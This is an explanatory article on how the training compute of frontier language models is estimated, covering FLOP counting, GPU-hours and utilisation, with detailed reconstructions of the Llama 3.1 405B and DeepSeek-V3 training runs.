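# Compute and token budgets of frontier model training in 2024

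## How the size of a training run is measured

A large language model is a program that predicts text one small piece at a time. It consists mostly of a long list of numbers, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Models have tended to get better as developers used more computation to train them, and developers have kept using more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that the computation used to train the largest models grew roughly four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024. It estimates that training took 3×10^23 arithmetic operations for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, 2×10^25 for GPT-4 by March 2023, and 5×10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra by the end of that year.

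Frontier models are those among the most capable at their release. They are usually also the ones trained with the most computation, and Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was in the top ten by training compute when it came out. Many proposals for regulating AI also use training compute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from an association of AI companies, describes it as a useful proxy for what a model can do until better tests mature. Few developers of the largest models publish the figure, so outsiders have to estimate it from other information.

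### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

A token is the unit of text a language model reads, often a short word or a fragment of a longer one. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. The web collection used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token. The ratio depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that a new tokenizer raised the average on a sample of English from 3.17 to 3.94 characters per token, so the same text takes about a fifth fewer tokens. Two developers who each announce 10 trillion tokens may therefore have used noticeably different amounts of text. Token counts also include repeats, so a model that reads 5 trillion tokens twice has trained on 10 trillion.

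A parameter is one of the numbers in a model that training adjusts. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and these are called its active parameters. Reflection's Beam model, for example, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

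A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second, and a TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second. The spelling is inconsistent in practice, and both "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" can mean either the total or the speed. Some sources count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch AI counts them as two, which matches how chip makers usually state performance.

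### Counting operations

One way to get at training compute needs only the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter when the model processes one token in training. In the forward pass, which computes the prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass works from the error in the prediction back through the layers to find which way each parameter should move. Each layer requires two calculations, each as large as its forward one. The first produces the corrections for the layer's own parameters, and the second produces the error signal for the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs to compute its corrections. The backward pass therefore adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six.

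JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide for programmers, derives the same result from matrix multiplication. If a layer multiplies an N × P matrix, with one row per token, by a P × M matrix of parameters, the forward pass takes 2NPM operations and the backward pass takes 4NPM. The total is 6NPM, and since the layer has P × M parameters, this equals 6 × parameters × tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used the rule in 2020, and Reflection's engineers still used it in November 2026.

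An estimate based only on parameter count leaves out some of the work of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to others in the same text. This work grows with the length of the text and has no parameters of its own. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the term because it was small for their models, which read 1,024 tokens at a time. Kempner Institute's *MFU*, the documentation of a training program, adds it back as 12 × layers × layer width × text length for each token. The term is still modest at the scale of 2024. In NVIDIA's breakdown for a 405-billion-parameter model reading 8,192 tokens at a time, it is just under 8 percent of the total. For Beam, where attention stays within single documents, the share in pretraining was about 2 percent.

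Taking total parameters for active ones does far more damage. For Beam it would inflate the answer 21-fold.

### Counting chip-time

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Most of the large training runs of 2024 outside Google, which has its own chip, the TPU, used Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) adapted for AI. An H100's peak speed depends on the number format. Nvidia lists it as 989 TFLOP/s in BF16, which stores each number in 16 bits, and 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP8, which uses 8 bits. Shorter numbers are faster to process but less precise. The format doesn't affect a count of operations, but anyone estimating compute from chip-time has to know or guess it.

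These are dense peaks, and data sheets often print figures twice as high. The higher figures assume sparsity, a chip feature that exploits a regular pattern of zeros in a model's parameters and doubles the standard rate, according to NVIDIA (2022). Ordinary training runs don't benefit from it. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* specification page lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, with a note that the values without sparsity are half as high. So 1,979 is the dense peak for FP8 but twice the dense peak for BF16.

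No run gets near the chips' peak speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation, often called "model FLOPs utilisation" or MFU, is the share of the peak that goes into the model's own arithmetic. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), following an earlier Google paper, defines it as the tokens per second a system achieves divided by the tokens per second it would achieve at peak speed. Calculations that the chips repeat to save memory do not count towards utilisation. Epoch AI's methods page, *Estimation*, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs, and Meta's 38 to 43 percent for its largest 2024 model is in the middle of that range.

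FP8 tends to speed up training but lower utilisation. In NVIDIA's benchmark on 576 H100s, one training step of a 405-billion-parameter model took 17.5 seconds in BF16, at 55 percent utilisation, and 11.0 seconds in FP8, at 44 percent. Utilisation fell because FP8 doubled the chips' peak throughput but made training only 1.6 times as fast. Applying the BF16 utilisation to an FP8 run will therefore overestimate its compute.

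### One run, both ways

Training a hypothetical dense model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, floating-point operations (FLOP), counting six operations per parameter per token.

If the developer trains in BF16 on 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation, each chip does 989 × 0.4, or about 396 TFLOP/s, of useful work, and the whole cluster does 3.96×10^18 FLOP/s. At that rate, 6×10^24 FLOP takes 1.52 million seconds, or about 18 days.

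Now suppose the developer kept the model's size and data secret, and an outsider knows only that 10,000 H100s ran for 18 days. At 40 percent utilisation, the chip-time formula gives 6.2×10^24 FLOP, which is off only because the days are rounded. But the outsider doesn't know the utilisation, and over Epoch AI's typical range the estimate varies from 4.6×10^24 to 7.7×10^24 FLOP. That spread is tolerable if the chip count and duration are right and the run used BF16.

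### How far the two counts agree

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared operation counts with hardware counts for 23 models, using Epoch AI's data. The two counts differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so the gap was much wider for some models. The European Commission (2025) describes both an "architecture-based" and a "hardware-based" approach in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. The trade outlet PPC Land reports in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* that a developer may use either if the result is accurate to within 30 percent. This margin is smaller than the average gap between the methods, but a developer knows its own utilisation and an outsider usually does not.

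Beam is a good model for comparing compute estimates based on operation counts and hardware use, because Reflection published nearly every input. Six times 23.4 billion active parameters times 23.8 trillion tokens is 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Pretraining used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days, each with a BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, at an average utilisation of 18 percent. Only 77 percent of the time went into steps that survived into the final model. The rest went to crashes, restarts and 1.7 days in which the company used the cluster for something else. Multiplying the hardware's total peak compute over the 21.9 days by the utilisation and the 77 percent share gives 3.6×10^24 FLOP, within 10 percent of the operation count.

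If Reflection had disclosed only the number of chips and days, an outsider who assumed 40 percent utilisation and no lost time would have estimated the run's compute at 1.0×10^25, three times too high. Utilisation covers only the time when the run is progressing, and lost time is a separate discount that estimators easily forget.

For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can. It is 90 percent confident that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of an estimate it labels "confident", within a factor of 10 of one labeled "likely" and within a factor of 31 of one labeled "speculative". Its figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and the duration of training. When there is too little information for either formula, Epoch AI sometimes uses benchmark imputation. It fits a curve of test scores against training compute for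 models where both are public, then uses the curve to estimate a model's undisclosed compute from its scores. This method assumes that the model needed about as much compute as the others to reach a given score.

### Splitting a budget between parameters and tokens

For a fixed amount of training compute, a developer who doubles the parameters has to halve the tokens. The compute-optimal split gives the lowest prediction error. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into size, and the models that followed were very large but trained on comparatively few tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 smaller models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow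 at the same rate. To test this, they used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. Developers adopted its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb.

The rule has held up, with some repairs. Hoffmann and colleagues described the prediction error L of a model with N parameters and D tokens as

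L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the error that no model can remove, and the other two terms are the penalties for too few parameters and too little text. Their published fit of this formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, at odds with their other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a chart in the paper and fitted it again. They got about 20, and traced the discrepancy to fitting software that had stopped too early. Their exponents were 0.35 for α and 0.37 for β. That near-equality matters, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains: the best ratio stays roughly constant as budgets grow only if the two exponents are about the same.

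The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less universal because it varies with the training data. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 suggested an optimum of about 41 at its planned compute budget. Meta also found that missing the optimum hurts performance less as compute budgets grow.

By 2024 many developers were deliberately training on far more tokens per parameter than the optimum. A model is trained once, but running it takes compute for every answer, and the amount rises with its active parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models far above the 20-to-1 line as deliberately overtrained to make a small model that is cheap to run. The invented model above, at 100 tokens per parameter, is one of these. At 20 to 1, the same 6×10^24 FLOP would have trained a model with about 224 billion parameters on 4.5 trillion tokens, and each token of output would have taken more than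 twice as much compute. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, although Chinchilla's rule came from dense models and applies only loosely to a mixture of experts.

### What counts as the run

The final training run is the run that produced the released model, excluding earlier experiments. The Joint Research Centre recommends counting only this run, arguing that discarded experiments advance the field in general more than they improve one model. R&D compute is larger because it includes all the compute a developer uses for research, experiments and training.

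The final run includes pretraining, in which the model reads most of its text, and post-training, which then shapes its behaviour. Post-training can no longer be assumed to take little compute. It was small for Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, where the Joint Research Centre put one post-training stage at about 5×10^20 FLOP, against 4×10^25 for training the underlying model. But after pretraining Beam, Reflection ran about 10,500 GPUs for some four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. This took roughly 7 million GPU-hours (each is one GPU running or reserved for one hour), against 3.2 million for pretraining. Most of those GPUs generated attempts, while a minority updated the parameters.

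Press reports and company statements also mix up four measures of hardware. The table illustrates them using the invented run and a made-up company that carries it out.

| Quantity | What it covers | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Every GPU the company has, including those that serve users | 100,000 |
| Chips in one cluster | GPUs on one network that can work on a single job | 25,000 |
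| Chips used in one run | GPUs assigned to training this model | 10,000 |
| GPU-hours | Chips used in the run × hours | 4.2 million |

Using the cluster's chip count instead of the run's in the chip-time formula overstates the compute by a factor of 2.5, and using the whole fleet's overstates it by a factor of 10. Real training runs also often use only part of a cluster. Meta built a cluster of 24,000 GPUs and used at most 16,000 of them to pretrain its largest Llama 3 model. Reflection allocated 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack to its main jobs and kept the other eight as spares for lighter work, so the 6,144 GPUs in its pretraining run imply about 6,900 installed.

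GPU-hours avoid part of this confusion, since 10,000 chips running for 18 days and 20,000 chips running for nine days give the same total. Companies also rent chips by the GPU-hour. But GPU-hours don't measure utilisation, and a GPU-hour on a GB300 has more than twice the peak BF16 capacity of one on an H100.

Developers spend months tuning and testing a model after pretraining, so some models released early in 2024 were trained in 2023, and some 2024 runs became public only in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, for example, came out in February 2025 but, as far as outsiders can tell, were trained mostly in 2024. The largest runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, so dating a run six months earlier or later changes its expected size by about a factor of two.

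## Llama 3.1 405B: the run Meta documented

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, along with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Anyone who accepted the licence could download the parameters. The 405B training run is the best documented of the very large runs of 2024, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives nearly every number an outsider needs to reconstruct it.

Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens and puts the training compute at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, almost 50 times as much as its largest Llama 2 model took. Six operations per parameter per token, multiplied by 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, gives 3.79×10^25. Meta almost certainly used the same formula, since the figures match so closely, in which case its figure leaves out attention. Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* repeats the multiplication and labels the result "confident", a grade that allows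 for an error of up to a factor of 3. The uncertainty for this model is more like 10 to 20 percent, mostly about what to count.

Llama 3.1 405B was roughly level with GPT-4. On MMLU, an exam-style test, it scored 87.3 percent, against 85.1 for GPT-4 and 89.1 for OpenAI's newer GPT-4o. Meta chose a dense design over a mixture of experts to keep training as stable as possible, according to its *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024). DeepSeek used a mixture of experts for DeepSeek-V3 later that year and needed far fewer GPU-hours.

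### How Meta chose the size

Meta had to split a compute budget of 3.8×10^25 FLOP between parameters and tokens. It could not try several splits at full scale, so it trained many small models and extrapolated from them.

The test runs had budgets between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. At each budget, Meta trained models of several sizes, which ranged from 40 million to 16 billion parameters over the whole series, and measured their prediction error on text held back from training. The errors at each budget form a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models can't learn much from all their text and the largest are trained on too little. Meta fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the compute-optimal model for that budget.

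This gave a series of budgets, each with its best number of tokens. Meta fitted a power law to them:

best number of tokens = A × C^α

where C is the training compute. Extended to 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the fit suggested a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens.

The constants Meta published, α = 0.53 and A = 0.29, give only about 10 trillion tokens, not the 16.55 trillion it reports. Meta presumably used constants with more digits, because at budgets this large the result depends heavily on the third decimal of α, and a value of 0.538 would be enough to restore Meta's figure. The recommended model size and token count also exceed Meta's planned compute budget by 5 percent, since training 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens takes 3.99×10^25 FLOP by the six-operation rule.

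Neither oddity matters much, because the U-shaped curves became flatter as the compute budget grew. Meta cites this flatness as its reason for choosing 405 billion parameters without worrying about the exact optimum. The model was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 38.5 tokens per parameter. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 560 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens, and that model would have been more expensive to run.

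The final run used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest test run, so Meta's estimate of the optimal model size, 402 billion parameters, relied on a long extrapolation. Nobody can confirm that estimate without more training runs at the same scale. But Meta also used the small models to predict the large model's benchmark scores, and that prediction can be checked.

Meta forecast the model's benchmark scores in two steps. It first related training compute to the probability that a model assigns to a test's correct answers. It then related that probability to the share of questions the model gets right, adding the older Llama 2 models because the small models score too poorly to show the upper part of the curve. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the forecast was only slightly below the finished model's score. This is decent evidence that results from the small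 runs carried over to the large one, though it doesn't directly test the choice of model size.

Even a hundred test runs at the top budget of 10^22 FLOP each would have added less than 3 percent to the compute of the final run.

### What the model read

Meta describes the final mix of training text as roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent non-English text. For 15.6 trillion tokens, that is about 7.8 trillion of general knowledge, 3.9 trillion of mathematics and reasoning, 2.7 trillion of code and 1.2 trillion of non-English text. These counts are approximate because Meta changed the proportions during the run. It raised the share of non-English and mathematical text, added more recent web pages towards the end and cut back on sources that turned out to be poor.

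The training data mix differs greatly from a random sample of the web. Meta built a classifier to sort web pages by type of knowledge and used it to reduce the share of overrepresented subjects such as arts and entertainment. To compare candidate mixes, it trained several small models on each, used their results to predict how a large model would perform, and then trained a larger model on the most promising mix.

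The 15.6 trillion tokens are what remained after Meta filtered a much larger amount of raw text. Meta removed duplicate URLs and near-duplicate documents, and then any line that occurred more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. This last filter removed menus and cookie warnings, but also good text that people quote often. Meta kept the filter because the models scored better with it. Meta also used Llama 2 to rate the quality of a sample of pages, then trained a smaller, faster model on those ratings to rate the rest.

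Training proceeds in steps, and the program adjusts all the parameters at once after each one. Meta increased the number of tokens per step during the run, from about 4 million at the start to 8 million soon after, and then to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. At those rates, 15.6 trillion tokens take about 1.1 million steps. That fits reasonably well with Meta's plan to reduce the size of the adjustments gradually over 1.2 million steps.

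For most of the run, Meta trained the model on passages of 8,192 tokens. Near the end, it lengthened them in six stages to about 131,000 tokens so that the model could handle book-length documents. These stages used around 800 billion tokens, and the paper is not entirely clear about whether the 15.6 trillion includes them. Its overview describes training on 15.6 trillion tokens with the shorter passages, "followed by" the long ones, which suggests that the 800 billion were additional. A newsletter article, *The State of the Art Is Open*, gives a training set of 16.4 trillion tokens, the sum of the two.

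Meta writes that it reduced the learning rate to zero over the final 40 million tokens and averaged several saved versions of the model from that period. The 40 million figure looks like a mistake, because at 16 million tokens per step it covers only two or three steps, too few to do either. Meta probably meant 40 billion, the amount it used when it tried the same procedure on its 8-billion-parameter model.

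### The cluster and its speed

Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 H100s, two thirds of a cluster of about 24,000. The cluster consisted of eight groups of 3,072 GPUs. All the GPUs within a group could communicate at full speed, but the network between groups had only a seventh of the capacity needed for that. The job needed at least six groups, so Meta had to arrange it to send little traffic between them.

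A model of this size doesn't fit on one GPU. Training requires storing each parameter and two running averages that guide its adjustment. At four bytes per number, this takes 4,860 gigabytes for 405 billion parameters, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Meta divided the model's layers into 16 consecutive stages and spread each stage across the eight GPUs of one server, where the connections are fastest. One copy therefore occupied 128 GPUs. With 16,384 GPUs, 128 copies could work on different text at the same time and combine their corrections after every step.

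Meta reports the speed for three configurations:

| GPUs | Tokens per passage | TFLOP/s per GPU | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% |

Going from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs lowered utilisation because Meta kept the tokens per step the same, so each copy of the model processed 16 passages per step instead of 32. The passages move through the 16 stages one after another, which leaves some stages idle at the beginning and end of each step. With fewer passages per step, the stages spend a larger share of their time idle. Meta could have given each copy more passages by increasing the tokens per step, but models tend to learn less from each token when steps are very large.

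At 400 TFLOP/s per GPU, all 16,384 GPUs together did 6.6×10^18 useful operations a second. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports 13.0×10^18 for a training run on 12,288 GPUs in November 2026. Each of those GPUs averaged 1,060 TFLOP/s, above the H100's theoretical peak in BF16. At that rate, they could do the arithmetic for Llama 3.1 405B in about 34 days, with a quarter fewer GPUs than Meta used.

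### An interruption every three hours

All the GPUs in such a run have to finish a step before any can begin the next, so one broken chip can stop the whole job. Meta reported 466 interruptions during a 54-day stretch of the run. Of these, 47 were planned, for instance to update software or change the data, and 419 were unplanned. The journalist Anton Shilov calculated that the unplanned interruptions averaged 7.76 a day, or about one every three hours.

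| Cause | Interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU main memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Other GPU faults | 48 | 11.5% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7.2% |

The first percentage in this table differs from the one in Meta's paper, which gives 30.1 percent for the 148 faulty GPUs. The counts in Meta's list add up to the correct total of 419, but its percentages add up to only 95, so the mistake is in the percentage. Meta also used the printed percentages to calculate that GPU problems of all kinds caused 58.7 percent of the unexpected interruptions. Based on the counts, the share is 64 percent. Data Center Dynamics printed the 148 and the 30.1 percent side by side, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* still used 30.1 percent in March 2026.

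Meta nevertheless reports that the cluster spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and significant manual intervention was needed only three times in the 54 days.

What made this possible was saving the state of the training often. A saved state is called a checkpoint, and after a failure the run resumes from the latest one and repeats whatever work came after it. Frequent checkpoints take up time, while infrequent ones mean more repeated work. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* models the trade-off like this:

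share of time lost ≈ c/t + t/(2F)

Here c is the time it takes to write a checkpoint, t is the interval between checkpoints, and F is the average time between failures. The second term contains a 2 because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is smallest when t is the square root of 2cF.

For Llama, Epoch AI estimated c by dividing the 4,860 gigabytes of training state by the 2,000 gigabytes a second that Meta's storage could sustain, which gives 2.4 seconds. With a failure every three hours, the best interval between checkpoints is about four minutes and the loss is 2.1 percent. Meta lost at least this much, because the formula leaves out the time to restart. Epoch AI separately estimates that reloading a checkpoint takes about five minutes, since all 128 copies of the model need one. Five minutes every three hours adds nearly 3 percent. Finding the broken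 part, swapping in a spare and the daily planned stops also take time, so a total loss somewhat under 10 percent is plausible.

The hardware held up well by the standards of earlier clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs at Meta, and 2.7 hours for the Llama run, a figure that seems to include planned interruptions. If failures had risen in proportion to the number of chips, the Llama run, with 16 times as many GPUs, would have stopped about every half hour. ByteDance has since lost less time, keeping 9,600 GPUs on useful training for 97 percent of a three-month period, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*.

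Throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because midday heat slowed the GPUs. When thousands of GPUs paused or resumed together, the data centre's power draw fell or rose by tens of megawatts, which Meta says strained the grid.

### Do the GPU-hours agree?

The model card, a page of basic facts that accompanies the download, provides another check on the run. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the card for all three sizes, lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model, or about 78 days on 16,384 GPUs. But 3.79×10^25 FLOP at 400 TFLOP/s per GPU takes only 26.3 million GPU-hours, or 67 days, which leaves about 4.5 million GPU-hours unexplained.

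Attention is probably part of the answer. By NVIDIA's count, it adds about 9 percent to the six-operation total when a model of this design processes 8,192 tokens at a time. Meta's total of 3.8×10^25 doesn't include attention, but the speeds Meta reports probably do. In passages of 131,072 tokens, attention takes at least two thirds as much arithmetic as the parameters. If the 380 TFLOP/s Meta reports for training at that length left attention out, the GPUs would have been doing over 630, which isn't plausible unless most of the documents were short. Counting attention in both the total and the speed raises the estimate from 67 days to about 73.

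Interruptions could account for the difference between 73 and 78 days. The cluster would have had to lose about 7 percent of its time, which is consistent with Meta's figure of "more than 90 percent" useful time.

Other factors could also help explain the gap. If the 800 billion tokens of long passages came on top of the 15.6 trillion, they would have taken at least another three and a half days. The card's hours for "training" may also include post-training, in which Meta adjusted the model over six rounds using example answers and human preferences. Together these factors would more than fill the gap, so some must be smaller than their upper limits or absent from the card's figure. Meta hasn't published a breakdown that would show which. Still, the two counts are compatible, and nothing suggests that Meta used much more compute than it reported.

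The 78 days are the shortest time in which 16,384 GPUs could have used the GPU-hours. Meta ran part of the training on 8,192 GPUs, and each day at that size would have lengthened the run.

Dividing Meta's compute by its GPU-hours gives an average of 341 TFLOP/s, or 35 percent of the H100's peak, with all lost time included. For a similar run where only the GPU-hours are known, 35 percent is a better assumption than 40 percent. Assuming 40 percent for Meta's run would give an estimate of 4.4×10^25 FLOP, 16 percent above Meta's figure. The same assumption produces a much larger error for Reflection's Beam.

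The result for the 405B model does not carry over to the smaller models. Meta's model card lists 7.0 million GPU-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.46 million for the 8-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the averages are about 250 and 140 TFLOP/s per GPU. Attention accounts for more of the computation in a small model, and any GPU-hours spent on work other than pretraining make up a larger share of the total when pretraining is short.

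### Figures that often go wrong

Meta published so many figures about the run that they are easy to mix up. Notebookcheck's article *Meta unveils biggest, smartest, royalty-free Llama 3.1 405B AI*, published the week of the release, contains three mistakes that have also appeared elsewhere.

Meta published its record of interruptions for only 54 days of the run, a period the paper calls a "snapshot", but many accounts give 54 days as the length of the whole run. Data Center Dynamics wrote of a "54-day" training run, *The Ghost in the Datacenter* did much the same in 2026, and Epoch AI treats the 54 days as the whole run in a footnote. Finishing in 54 days would have required each of the 16,384 GPUs to average 496 TFLOP/s without interruption, well above the fastest speed Meta reports. The error doesn't affect Epoch AI's estimate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, because the GPU-hours and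 the failures cover the same 54 days. But compute estimates based on 54 days will be too low. At 400 TFLOP/s, even with no lost time, the result is 3.1×10^25 FLOP.

Notebookcheck also reports that the model was trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. That was the amount Meta extrapolated to be optimal, but it used 15.6 trillion. The difference is only 6 percent, and the error is hard to spot because 16.55 trillion is so close to the 16.4 trillion total that includes long-context training.

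Training all three Llama 3.1 models took 39.3 million GPU-hours. Notebookcheck attributed that total to the 405B model alone, which overstates the model's hours, and any cost estimate based on them, by 27 percent. The article's emissions figure of 11,390 tonnes of CO2 equivalent also covers all three models, and the 405B model's share was 8,930 tonnes. The article's own numbers are enough to reveal the mistake, because using 39.3 million GPU-hours in 54 days would have taken about 30,300 GPUs, and Meta's entire cluster had about 24,000.

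## DeepSeek-V3: a run priced at $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023, released DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024. It let anyone download the parameters, as Meta had done with Llama 3.1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's size, the number of training tokens, the chips used and the GPU-hours, so outsiders can reconstruct this run about as well as Meta's. It also prices the run at $5.576 million. A month later, people were arguing over whether DeepSeek had hidden most of its spending.

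DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs. The H800 is the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for export to China. It does arithmetic as fast as an H100, but the links between the GPUs in a server carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Price at $2 an hour |
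|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, not a bill that anyone paid. In the same passage, DeepSeek writes that the total covers "only the official training" and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one ingredient of a model to see how much it contributes.)

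Context extension prepared the model for texts of up to 128,000 tokens. It used about 126 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the amount in pretraining, but each took about five times as much GPU time as a pretraining token because of the extra attention computation. Post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, or less than two and a half hours on the full cluster. In that stage, V3 learned partly from answers generated by an early model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU-hours don't include the time used to make that model.

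### The length of the run

Pretraining took 3.3×10^24 FLOP by the six-operation rule (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens). Epoch AI made the same calculation in January 2025. The 2.664 million GPU-hours come to 54 days on 2,048 GPUs. Dividing the operations by the GPU-hours gives an average of 343 TFLOP/s per GPU.

The rule leaves out the operations used for attention. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, puts training at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule. That would raise the total to 3.7×10^24 operations.

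DeepSeek's total of 2,664,000 GPU-hours appears to be a rounded rate multiplied by the token count, rather than a measured figure. DeepSeek reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and 14.8 times 180,000 is exactly 2,664,000. Zhao and colleagues also give a training speed for V3 of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs, from a comparison of two network layouts. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.2 days, which is all the time that 2,664,000 GPU-hours allow on 2,048 GPUs. That leaves no time for crashes and restarts, or for the opening phase, in which DeepSeek used smaller and presumably less efficient steps.

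The missing time is probably small. Meta's run had about one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, V3's cluster would have stopped about once a day, 53 times in all, and losing half an hour each time would add 2 percent. DeepSeek also reports that it never had to return to an earlier version of the model because of a jump in prediction error. Pretraining may actually have taken 2.7 or 2.8 million GPU-hours.

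### Utilisation of 17 percent, or 44

Utilisation is hard to work out because it depends on the peak speed in the denominator, and a run in mixed formats has no single peak. DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in FP8 and kept attention and a few other sensitive steps in BF16 or higher.

| Operations counted | TFLOP/s per GPU | Peak used, in TFLOP/s | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 343 | 1,979 (FP8, SXM version) | 17% |
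| Parameters only | 343 | about 1,500 (FP8, PCIe version) | 23% |
| Parameters only | 343 | 989 (BF16) | 35% |
| Parameters and half the attention grid | 385 | 989 (BF16) | 39% |
| Parameters and the whole attention grid | 432 | 989 (BF16) | 44% |

Epoch AI arrived at 23 percent by assuming that DeepSeek had the PCIe version of the H800. That version fits an ordinary expansion slot and is slower than the SXM version, which sits directly on a server's board. Zhao and colleagues later described the chips as SXM, so the same method should have given 17 percent.

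The two highest figures come from Zhao and colleagues, who measured against the BF16 peak and included attention. A token attends only to the tokens before it, so about half the grid of token pairs is unused. One figure counts only the half in use, and the other counts the whole grid, as some training software does.

All five figures are for the same chips doing the same work, but the choice of figure matters a lot when estimating compute from GPU-hours alone. Assuming 35 percent of the BF16 peak, the average for Llama 3.1 405B, gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP for V3, which is almost exactly right. Assuming 40 percent of the FP8 peak gives 7.6×10^24 FLOP, more than twice the true figure. The first estimate is accurate partly by luck, because FP8 sped up the chips and the mixture of experts slowed them down by about as much.

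### Where the saving came from

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion | 10.9 |
| Tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.66 million | 11.6 |
| Average TFLOP/s per GPU | 341 | 343 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek used about an eleventh to a twelfth of Meta's compute and GPU-hours, and its GPUs did no more useful arithmetic per hour than Meta's. The first row of the table accounts for nearly all of the saving. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, Meta's run would have been priced at $62 million.

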